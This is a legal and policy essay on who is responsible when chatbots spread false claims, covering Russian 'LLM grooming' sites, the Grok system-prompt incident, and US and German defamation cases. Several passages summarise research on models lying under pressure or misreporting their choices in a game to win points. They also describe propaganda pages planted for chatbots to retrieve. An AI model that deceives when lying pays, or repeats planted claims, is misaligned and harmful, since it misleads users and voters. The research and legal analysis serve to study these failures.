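The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network aims its pages at chatbots more than at human readers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) counts 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The evidence of intent is unusually direct. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

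It is less clear how well this works. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. They correctly identified the claims as disinformation in another 48 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Later audits produced very different numbers:

- *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots in April 2025. Only 5 percent of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered, a gap known as a data void.
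- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent matched Kremlin narratives when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.
- The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) looked only at data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers. Many of those answers named the Russian source or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude in about a fifth.

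These results differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Chatbots seldom repeat a planted claim when asked an ordinary question about the war, but they often do when asked about a village that only Kremlin-aligned sites mention. Deliberate planting also seems to explain only a small part of the Russian material in chatbots' answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The Pravda network accounted for 1 percent of the citations to sources that hostile states own or influence. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

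When a planted page does cause a false answer, the person who planted it intended to deceive. Under a long-standing doctrine in criminal law, someone who gets an unsuspecting courier to deliver poison is as guilty as if he had delivered it himself, and the courier is called an "innocent agent". A propagandist who uses a chatbot to deliver a false polling date is in much the same position. His intent does not pass to the company that runs the chatbot, just as the poisoner's does not pass to the courier.

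Prosecuting him would be difficult because he may be in Moscow and because a prosecutor would have to show that his page produced the answer. GDI tried blocking 191 suspect sites from Claude's search results. The number of matched answers in which the sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one, but how often the answers agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a planted page can appear among a chatbot's sources without causing its error.

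### An employee who changes the instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which is a set of standing instructions added to every conversation. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. South Africa's government strongly denies that any such genocide is happening. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

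In this case a person chose the message, but he may not have known it was false. If the employee sincerely believed the genocide was real, he was spreading misinformation, and an offence that requires the speaker to know the claim is false would not cover him. His instructions prove what he wanted Grok to write, but a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as his messages to colleagues, to prove what he believed.

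An employee's intent may not count as the company's. In civil cases, courts commonly make employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the conduct. But criminal courts in many countries look for a guilty mind among senior managers. Blaming an "unauthorised modification" is therefore a better defence to a criminal charge than to a claim for compensation. A written instruction is also much easier to prove than a slant acquired in training, such as the one the activist Robby Starbuck alleged when he sued over false accusations.

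### Users who ask leading questions

A user who has a chatbot write a fake election notice and then posts it intends to deceive, just as if he had written it himself. Leading questions are harder to classify. Suppose someone has heard a rumour and asks, "What was the councillor convicted of?" The question assumes a conviction, so the most natural-sounding answer names a crime. But the user wants the truth and doesn't know that his wording makes an invented answer more likely. If he repeats the answer after learning that it is false, he is responsible for his own statement, but nobody intended the chatbot's original answer to deceive.

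Users can also affect an answer without leading the chatbot or asking for propaganda, as when a Russian-speaking voter writes in her own language. In the Latvian audit, 34.6 percent of answers to questions in Russian cited hostile-state sources, compared with 4 percent of answers to those in Latvian.

### Can the model itself deceive?

Philosophers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews the dispute over whether a language model can meet this definition. Some philosophers think models are connected to the world in the right way to have beliefs or intentions. Others think models learn only the patterns of language and lack the contact with its meaning that beliefs require.

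A functional definition of deception avoids this dispute because it depends on what a signal does. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) borrows its definition from research on animals. An anglerfish waggles a lure, and when a smaller fish approaches the lure as if it were food, the anglerfish eats the fish. A biologist can call this deception without deciding what the anglerfish intends. Likewise, a model's output is deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and if fooling the recipient would help achieve the goal in the model's instructions. The wrong Nevada deadline is not deceptive by this definition, because misleading the voter does not help the chatbot do anything it was told to do.

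Some writers go further and count any output that creates a false belief as deception. Jones and Bergen point out that this makes it harder to separate haphazard falsehoods from "strategic deception", their term for falsehoods that appear only when an incentive or an instruction favours them.

#### Separating lies from errors

Many tests of a model's honesty really measure how many facts it knows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately. They wrote about 1,500 examples, each concerning a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

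1. *Apply pressure.* The researchers give the model a task that creates an incentive to misstate the fact, such as writing a favourable press statement.
2. *Ask neutrally.* They ask about the same fact several times without the pressure. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.
3. *Compare.* A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Whether the belief is true is a separate measure, which they call accuracy.

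A model that gives Arizona's old deadline under both conditions is therefore inaccurate but not lying. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples that produced a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Companies have since replaced these models, but one pattern may matter for newer ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so more knowledge alone does not seem to prevent lying.

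These numbers don't measure how often models lie to people who simply want information. Ren and colleagues wrote a motive for lying into the MASK prompts, so they built in the intent to mislead instead of testing for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists one type of example in which the system prompt privately gives the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. If an airline did that to hide a refund policy, a court could find the intent to deceive in the airline's instructions.

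#### Deception without an obvious motive

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in response to neutral questions. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. Some chains were complete, while others had a missing link. After a broken chain, the researchers also asked a shorter question that depended on the same link. Leaving out their corrections for a model's general preference for "yes" or "no", they calculated two scores:

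$$\rho=\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{complete chain})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{broken chain})}$$

$$\delta=P(\text{long question wrong and short question right})$$

A $\rho$ far from zero means the model favours one conclusion, for instance that people are connected. A high $\delta$ means it often contradicts its own correct answer to the easier question. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, because a consistent mistake can push $\rho$ away from zero and guessing can raise $\delta$. But both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. They take this as evidence of a hidden aim.

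A simpler explanation is that the model can trace a chain of five people but not one of forty, and assumes a connection whenever it loses track. It would then get the long complete chains right and the long broken ones wrong, so $\rho$ would be high. It would also answer the short questions correctly, so $\delta$ would be high. The two scores would rise together even though the model never had the right answer to the long question and so was not lying.

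Wu and colleagues also tested a leading question by telling two models that the user had a "strong intuition" that a path existed. This pushed both models towards inventing connections but hardly changed how often they contradicted themselves. A user's hint can apparently shift a model's answers without making the model more deceptive in Wu and colleagues' sense.

Taylor and Bergen's experiment makes ignorance a less likely explanation. They had 18 models play a simple game against another player. The model chose A or B and sent a message about its choice, and then the other player chose. The model's choice was already in the text it was processing, so it had the relevant fact. Eleven models misreported their choice more often when a false message could win points than when every outcome was worth zero, although the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four after a stricter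 statistical correction. Eleven models also misreported more often when the message arrived in time to influence the other player. Eight models sent fewer false messages when reminded that lying is morally wrong.

This is fairly good evidence that some models selectively produce false statements when they are useful. It comes from an artificial game and mostly from older models, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Taylor and Bergen also do not claim that the models intended anything.

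### Why a deceptive model is still not a legal person

A model that misstates a fact it can otherwise report correctly needs a different remedy from one that hallucinates. If a model has never encountered France's new registration deadline, the developer can supply it. If the model gives the right date in response to a neutral question but the wrong one when a false answer would please the user, it already has the information, and the developer has to find out what in the prompt or training favors the false answer.

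A model's correct answer to a neutral question can help a claimant show carelessness, because it suggests that the company could have prevented the false answer. The correct answer does not show that anyone at the company knew of the false one. A correct date in a model is more like the unchecked articles in the newspaper's files in *Sullivan* than like an editor's knowledge.

Neither kind of falsehood makes the model a legal person, an entity that can have its own rights and duties. Legal personality has little to do with the ability to deceive. Anglerfish deceive without being legal persons, and New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person although it cannot deceive anyone. Legislatures and courts grant this status for practical reasons, such as letting a company own property and pay its debts. A chatbot has no money to pay compensation, and a fine would not deter it.

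In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act themselves but have no legal status and sometimes no identifiable human in charge. Declaring a chatbot a legal person would not put an identifiable human in charge of it.

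Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also separate legal status from responsibility. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They rely partly on experiments in which AI agents persisted in a goal and developed their own strategies. This approach could suit a chatbot that invents reasons to keep customers from cancelling a subscription, but it suits an isolated wrong date much less well, because that error isn't part of a strategy to reach a goal.

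### The programmer's state of mind

Courts have had to decide what a company knew when its software acted without human involvement. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The program's author, Mr Boonen, had included a fallback that offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price, when the exchange had almost no orders. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied the list of orders and triggered automatic purchases for two customers at B2C2's price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

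Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) therefore looked at what the programmer knew, and made three points that bear on chatbots:

- *The type of mistake is enough.* Programmers are not prophets, so nobody has to prove that Boonen foresaw the exact error. The court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to exploit this.
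- *Later knowledge counts.* The relevant period runs from the programming to the trade. A company that discovers the mistake in between and leaves its program running to profit from it cannot rely on its earlier ignorance.
- *Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.* The court quoted an earlier judgment on "Nelsonian knowledge", named after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye so as not to see a signal.

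B2C2 won because Boonen had included the high price mainly to protect the firm and had not foreseen the chain of events that led to the trades.

The point about programming is not easily applied to language models. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the court could trace a trade to the instruction that caused it and ask why Boonen had written it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems without this property. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, but even if it always gave the same answer, no programmer would have written an instruction to give the Lyon voter the date of 31 December. The rule about later knowledge fits better, because it depends on a decision that people at AI companies do make, which is to leave the system running. However, *Quoine* also required an aim to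 exploit the mistake, and OpenAI has nothing to gain from a wrong deadline.

### Is a known error rate the same as knowledge?

An AI company can be practically certain that its chatbot will give some false answers, even though each answer is probably true. The law generally does not treat this statistical certainty as intent or as knowledge of a particular harm. A firm that builds a long tunnel can predict that some workers will be injured, but nobody says it injured them intentionally. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law counts near-certainty of harm as intent only if the harm will fall on a particular person or on someone in a small, localised group. This seems right for chatbots too. Otherwise every encyclopedia and newspaper would count as knowingly publishing falsehoods, since their editors also know that some errors get through.

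But general knowledge can become specific if the company looks more closely. Suppose a chatbot answers a million election questions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. The company knows that about 10,000 answers are false but not which ones. Its engineers then sort the results by topic and find that 1,700 of 2,000 answers about Arizona's signature deadline give the old rule. The overall error rate hasn't changed, but the company now knows that the next answer to this question has an 85 percent chance of being false, so leaving the error uncorrected would be reckless.

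A specific complaint can have the same effect as sorting the results. If it quotes the question, the false answer and the official rule, the company learns of the error once the complaint reaches someone whose knowledge counts as the company's. The company learns nothing new from a general complaint that its chatbot is unreliable on elections. Even a specific complaint gives the company knowledge about later answers only if they contain the same error. A company that corrects Arizona's deadline after a complaint may still not know that its answer about Utah is wrong.

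Under knowledge-based rules, therefore, a company that tests its chatbot topic by topic acquires knowledge that can be used against it, while one that never tests can truthfully plead ignorance. The rule about deliberate ignorance helps only if the company that didn't test already suspected a particular problem and avoided confirming it. A negligence standard closes this gap because a court can count the failure to test against the company.

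### Objective standards for "risky agents"

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also start from the problem that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by replacing people with AI programs, which have no intentions in the human sense. They place responsibility on the people who design, deploy and use the programs. They propose judging these people by objective standards, based on what they did or could have foreseen and not on what they were thinking.

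Such standards can work in two ways. A court can assume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can ignore intent and require a certain level of care. Assuming intent is a problem with chatbots because wrong answers are foreseeable, so the company in the Arizona example would have "intended" all 10,000 of its errors, including those it had tried hard to prevent. This approach also faces a constitutional obstacle in American criminal cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts.

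Requiring companies to take care is more promising. A court could ask whether the company tested its chatbot on recent rule changes or ignored a specific complaint, and a firm that uses software would be treated no more leniently than one that uses staff. But proof of carelessness would not satisfy a law that expressly requires knowledge or purpose, such as Minnesota's offence of spreading false voting information. A legislature would have to change the law, and the actual-malice rule would limit what it could change for lawsuits by American public officials.

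### What California's AB 316 changes

California has legislated on a narrower point. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. (A court in Hamm, Germany, has also considered the relevance of a chatbot's autonomy.)

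The law removes an excuse but does not create a new right to compensation. Suppose a chatbot tells a Californian that she can safely mix two household cleaners, and the fumes injure her lungs. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the model produced the advice on its own. She still has to prove the rest of her claim, which for negligence means showing that the company owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, that the advice caused her injury, and what losses she suffered. AB 316 expressly lets the company dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. For instance, it could point out that she had read the warning on the bottle.

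AB 316 helps a Californian councillor even less if a chatbot falsely describes him as a convicted fraudster. If he has to prove actual malice, the company can probably still argue that none of its staff had seen the accusation, because that argument denies an element of his claim without blaming the software.

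## Who answers when a model invents facts about a named person or company?

A false accusation of a crime is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a wrong voting deadline, because it has an identifiable victim with an obvious reason to sue. In the United States, the victim usually asks for money under defamation law and has to show that the AI company was at fault. A German court can order the company to stop repeating the claim even if nobody was careless. Individuals can also use European data protection law, which requires companies to keep information about people accurate.

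### What an American claimant has to prove

The details differ between states, but a defamation claim generally has four parts:

1. *A false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant.* Readers must be able to take the words as a factual claim, so an obvious joke or a pure opinion does not count.
2. *Publication.* Someone other than the claimant must have received the statement. One person is enough, so an answer in a private chat can qualify.
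3. *Fault.* A private person must prove at least negligence. A public official or public figure must prove actual malice, and the evidence for it must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil courts normally use.
4. *Harm.* Some states presume harm when the accusation is especially serious, such as a crime. Others, including Tennessee, require evidence of it.

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a councillor is a convicted fraudster, the councillor can easily prove publication, because the user received the statement, but will find it harder to prove fault.

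### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist called Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's answer falsely named Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, so Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three independent grounds:

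- *The answer did not state "actual facts".* Georgia courts ask how a reasonable reader in the recipient's position would understand the words. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, this standard allows the reader "time for reflection". Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had received warnings about errors, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. The judge concluded that a reader in his position would have checked the answer before believing it.
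- *OpenAI was not at fault.* Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that the company knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, whatever care it took, which is strict liability and not negligence. She also held that Walters was a public figure and had not proved actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not offer any evidence to the contrary.
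- *Walters had lost nothing.* He admitted this when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reported.

The first ground would matter most if other courts adopted it broadly. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to the disclaimers and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. An analysis published by the think tank AEI welcomes the ruling because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. But if a general warning were always enough, no chatbot company could ever lose a defamation case, as Goldman argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A newspaper could hardly accuse a councillor of fraud and then rely on a notice that some of its stories may be wrong. The ruling doesn't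 have to go that far, because Riehl had specific reasons to distrust this answer, which someone looking up a councillor before a local election may not have.

The negligence ruling is easier to defend. The judge wrote that Walters had identified no case holding a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". But OpenAI won on this point because Walters presented no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A better-prepared claimant could call an expert to explain which checks were available and what they would have cost. Goldman also notes that comparing OpenAI to its industry is a problem because OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the standard.

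### Volokh's argument about notice

In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that public figures could prove actual malice by relying on what a company learns from a specific complaint. Suppose the councillor sends the company the invented answer and proof that he has no conviction. If the people who handle his complaint take no reasonable steps to block the accusation and the chatbot repeats it to other users, he can argue that the company published it with actual malice.

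American courts have applied similar reasoning to messages that nobody at a business wrote. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote an insulting message about a woman, with her telephone number, on the wall of a tavern's men's room. Her husband called the tavern to demand its removal, and the bartender said he would get to it when he had time. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owners liable for leaving the message up after learning of it. An AI company is more closely connected to the words than the tavern owners were, because its own software generated them, but it cannot remove them as easily.

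People could misuse a rule based on notice. A politician with a real conviction could also complain, and a cautious company might block true statements to avoid a dispute. Requiring complaints to include evidence the company can check, such as court records or the absence of a newspaper article the chatbot cited, would reduce this risk. Blocking can also affect other people with the same name, as OpenAI's filter for Brian Hood did.

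This argument would not have helped Walters, who never complained to OpenAI, but James Keene did complain to Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene's story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which he goes undercover in a prison to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, and the software may have confused the two men. Keene says he complained twice in May and again after late June, and that Google apologised privately for an error by its AI.

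Google asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss Keene's case. In January 2026 it argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews for fact because of the disclaimers, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September, partly because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice.

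His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 shows why the scope of a notice matters. Keene alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence. If Google had learned in 2025 that this was false, the repetition is good evidence for him. But he also complains about Overviews describing him as a gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". A notice that he is not a murderer would not have informed Google that these later claims were false.

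### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In December 2023 he discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and he complained in posts on X that tagged Google and several executives. A Google employee corresponded with him until February 2024, when she wrote that she had failed to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck sent two further complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both.

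Starbuck then sued over 22 answers that Google's AI gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The answers falsely stated, among other things, that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He had sued Meta over the Capitol claim and later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

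On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit against Google. Her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), did not decide whether Starbuck's allegations were true. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that they are and asks whether he could possibly win, even if success is improbable. Google conceded, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and made three arguments:

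1. *Nobody had seen the answers.* Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received them. He mentioned two unnamed people who had asked him about accusations they had seen. He also relied on a statement by Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this figure could be right.
2. *There was no actual malice.* Google argued that its warnings about errors ruled this out. The judge could not consider the warnings because no evidence yet showed what they said or who had seen them.
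3. *There was no harm.* Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, which does not presume harm. The judge held that his fear of being attacked over the false accusations would be enough there too.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but that ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence. The two states also differ on what the recipient has to believe. Riehl's disbelief helped OpenAI in Georgia, but in Delaware Starbuck only has to prove that a third party would understand that the accusations were defamatory, not that any recipient believed them.

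#### The chatbot's account of its own design

Starbuck's most unusual evidence of malice is an alleged admission by Google's AI of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If the admission is real and accurate, the false answers would be deliberate disinformation by the company. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately.

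This is a defensible reading of Delaware's procedural rules, but the chatbot's admission is very weak evidence. A chatbot produces statements about its own design in the same way as any other sentence, normally without access to the company's internal records, and a user who keeps asking about bias makes a confession more likely. Starbuck's case also requires the court to accept the chatbot's statements about Google's motives and the 2.8 million users while treating its statements about him as invented. Google made much the same objection, and the judge answered that dismissing the admission now would mean assuming that the AI never tells the truth.

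Documents and witnesses would be much better evidence than the chatbot's admission. Google's records should show whether anyone trained the model to disparage Starbuck, much as xAI's system prompt showed that someone had changed Grok's instructions about South Africa. If the records contain no sign of such training, the admission is probably another hallucination.

#### Whose knowledge counts?

The complaints to Google's legal department are a stronger basis for the claim because they fit Volokh's argument closely. Starbuck says he told Google about the falsehoods before any of the 22 answers appeared and that Google did nothing. But the court hasn't seen the complaints, so the judge doesn't know which accusations they mentioned. If they mentioned only the old claim linking him to a white supremacist, they didn't alert Google to accusations about a shooting.

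Starbuck also has to show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, which American courts call bringing the state of mind "home" to them. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor. An AI answer has no equivalent, and Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling the engineers who control the output. Adams would not assume this, because a team creates and manages an AI system, and the legal department might be part of it.

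Her approach seems right. If only an engineer's knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to a department with no power over the model. A fairer test would be whether the complaint reached people whose job was to act on it or pass it on.

### Wolf River's lost contracts

Public figures like Walters and Starbuck must meet the strictest fault requirement. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, may have an easier case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed customers cancelling in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen a claim on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the firm over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025.

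Wolf River says that Google's summary cited many sources, none of which contained the accusation. The company also describes specific losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer withdrew from because of what Google had displayed. It puts its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses.

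If a court agrees that Wolf River is a private claimant, the company only has to show that Google was careless, and the missing sources are some evidence of that. Google had both the summary and the cited pages, so Wolf River can argue that reasonably designed software would have compared them before displaying an accusation about a named business. Walters offered the Georgia court no argument as specific as this.

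No court appears to have decided whether Google was careless. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but it had missed a 30-day deadline, so a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026. It still seemed to be pending there in early December.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

All these cases could fail if AI companies had the immunity that American law gives websites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". So someone defamed by a Facebook post can sue its author but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so immunity for OpenAI or Google depends on whether the company is at least partly responsible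 for what its model writes.

The argument for immunity is that outside authors supply the training text and the retrieved web pages, the user supplies the question, and the software merely processes them. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives this argument some support. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search preview placed the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. The words belonged to a different case listed just before his on the same page, and Google's software had shortened the text between them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, although the preview gave a false impression that no author had intended.

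But even that preview consisted of words from a page someone else had written. Wolf River says no page contained the accusation against it. Volokh argues that Section 230 does not cover such output, because it is hard to identify "another" provider of a statement that first appeared in Google's summary. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Volokh's reading seems the better one for invented facts. The immunity has a stronger basis when a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, because another person supplied that claim.

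The answer also determines whether complaints have legal effect. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even after the victim has told it about a defamatory post. If the same immunity covered chatbots, Google could ignore Starbuck's complaints and Volokh's argument would fail. The EU's hosting exemption, by contrast, can end once a company learns of illegal content.

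American appeals courts do not appear to have decided whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their chatbots write, partly because companies have not pressed the issue. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds. Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, perhaps because it was reluctant to argue that its AI's answers are somebody else's words.

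### The Munich judgment on Google's "own content"

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It also stated that the publishing house and its subsidiary lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and frequently changed names to avoid recognition, and it linked them to companies with which they had no connection. A second search six days later produced similar claims, including one about bills for telephone calls that had never taken place.

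The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning on 2 February. Google replied that the email address they used could not handle complaints and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced a largely similar text. The publishers applied for an injunction, and on 28 May 2026 the regional court granted most of what they wanted. The judgment, 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026), is preliminary, so the court relied on sworn statements and documents instead of a full trial.

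#### Why the words were Google's

Germany's highest civil court has long held that a search engine listing other people's pages has to act only after it receives a specific notice of an obvious violation, because it cannot check the whole internet. Google asked LG München I to apply the same rule, but the court refused for two main reasons.

First, besides finding pages, the software answered the question with "Yes", summarised the results in its own words, arranged them under headings such as typical features of the scam, and advised readers what to do. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms, so the court attributed the answer to Google.

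The second reason, which the court considered more important, was that the Overview contained claims that were not in any of the linked pages. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers. The software had apparently combined facts about separate companies. This faithfulness error worked against Google because Google could not point to anyone else who had made the claim.

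The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue. When a search engine links to a defamatory page, the victim can sue the page's author, but here the authors had written nothing false about the publishers. For the same reasons, the DSA's hosting exemption did not apply.

Google also argued that users can check the summary through its links and that people know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I held that a publisher is not excused just because readers could have discovered the truth by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The judges also saw a contradiction in Google's position, because an AI Overview that users had to verify link by link would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This reasoning is more persuasive than the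 treatment of disclaimers in *Walters*, at least for ordinary searchers, who have less reason to be suspicious than Riehl had.

#### Did Google need a warning?

The judgment is less strict than its headline suggests. The court acknowledged that it might make sense to require Google to check an Overview only after someone complains, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It rejected Google's argument that the violation also had to be obvious at first sight. Google could compare its summary with the cited pages without contacting anyone, but had not done so even after the complaints.

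In practice, the Munich approach may be close to Volokh's. Both work best for a victim who has told the company about a specific falsehood. But in Munich the publishers did not have to prove what anyone at Google believed, and Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. Google pointed to unhappy customers on review sites, which the court found insufficient. In the United States, the claimant generally has to prove falsity when the subject is of public concern.

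Google's freedom of expression also counted for less in Munich than it probably would in an American court. The judges treated "known for dubious practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. But they reasoned that an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it did not express any person's conviction and mainly served Google's business. The opinion also rested on false facts. The court paid little attention to what readers gain from AI Overviews, observing only that people can find information on the internet without them. This is one of the weaker parts of the judgment, because people can also manage without many useful products.

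#### The claims that failed

The publishers lost on two points. The first was the Overview's claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. Using a debt collector is not shameful in itself, so the publishers had to prove the claim false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. The second was an alleged accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. The court found no such accusation in either Overview. A reader might have drawn that conclusion, but the court could not forbid Google to publish something it had not published.

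These limits matter for chatbots because a false answer often mixes invented details with harmless or accurate ones. A claimant has to save the exact text and show which parts are false. The publishers had screenshots and emails from the day of each search, but someone who hears about an answer from a friend may find that the model now words it differently.

Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*), so a higher court could still give AI Overviews some of the leniency that ordinary search results receive.

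### Hamburg and Frankfurt

Two German courts had ruled on AI answers in September 2025. Hamburg's regional court granted the campaign group Campact a preliminary injunction against xAI. A Grok post on X had stated that taxpayers' money helped to fund Campact, which says it is funded by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. This was easier than in Munich because the post appeared under Grok's own account and did not accompany a list of search results.

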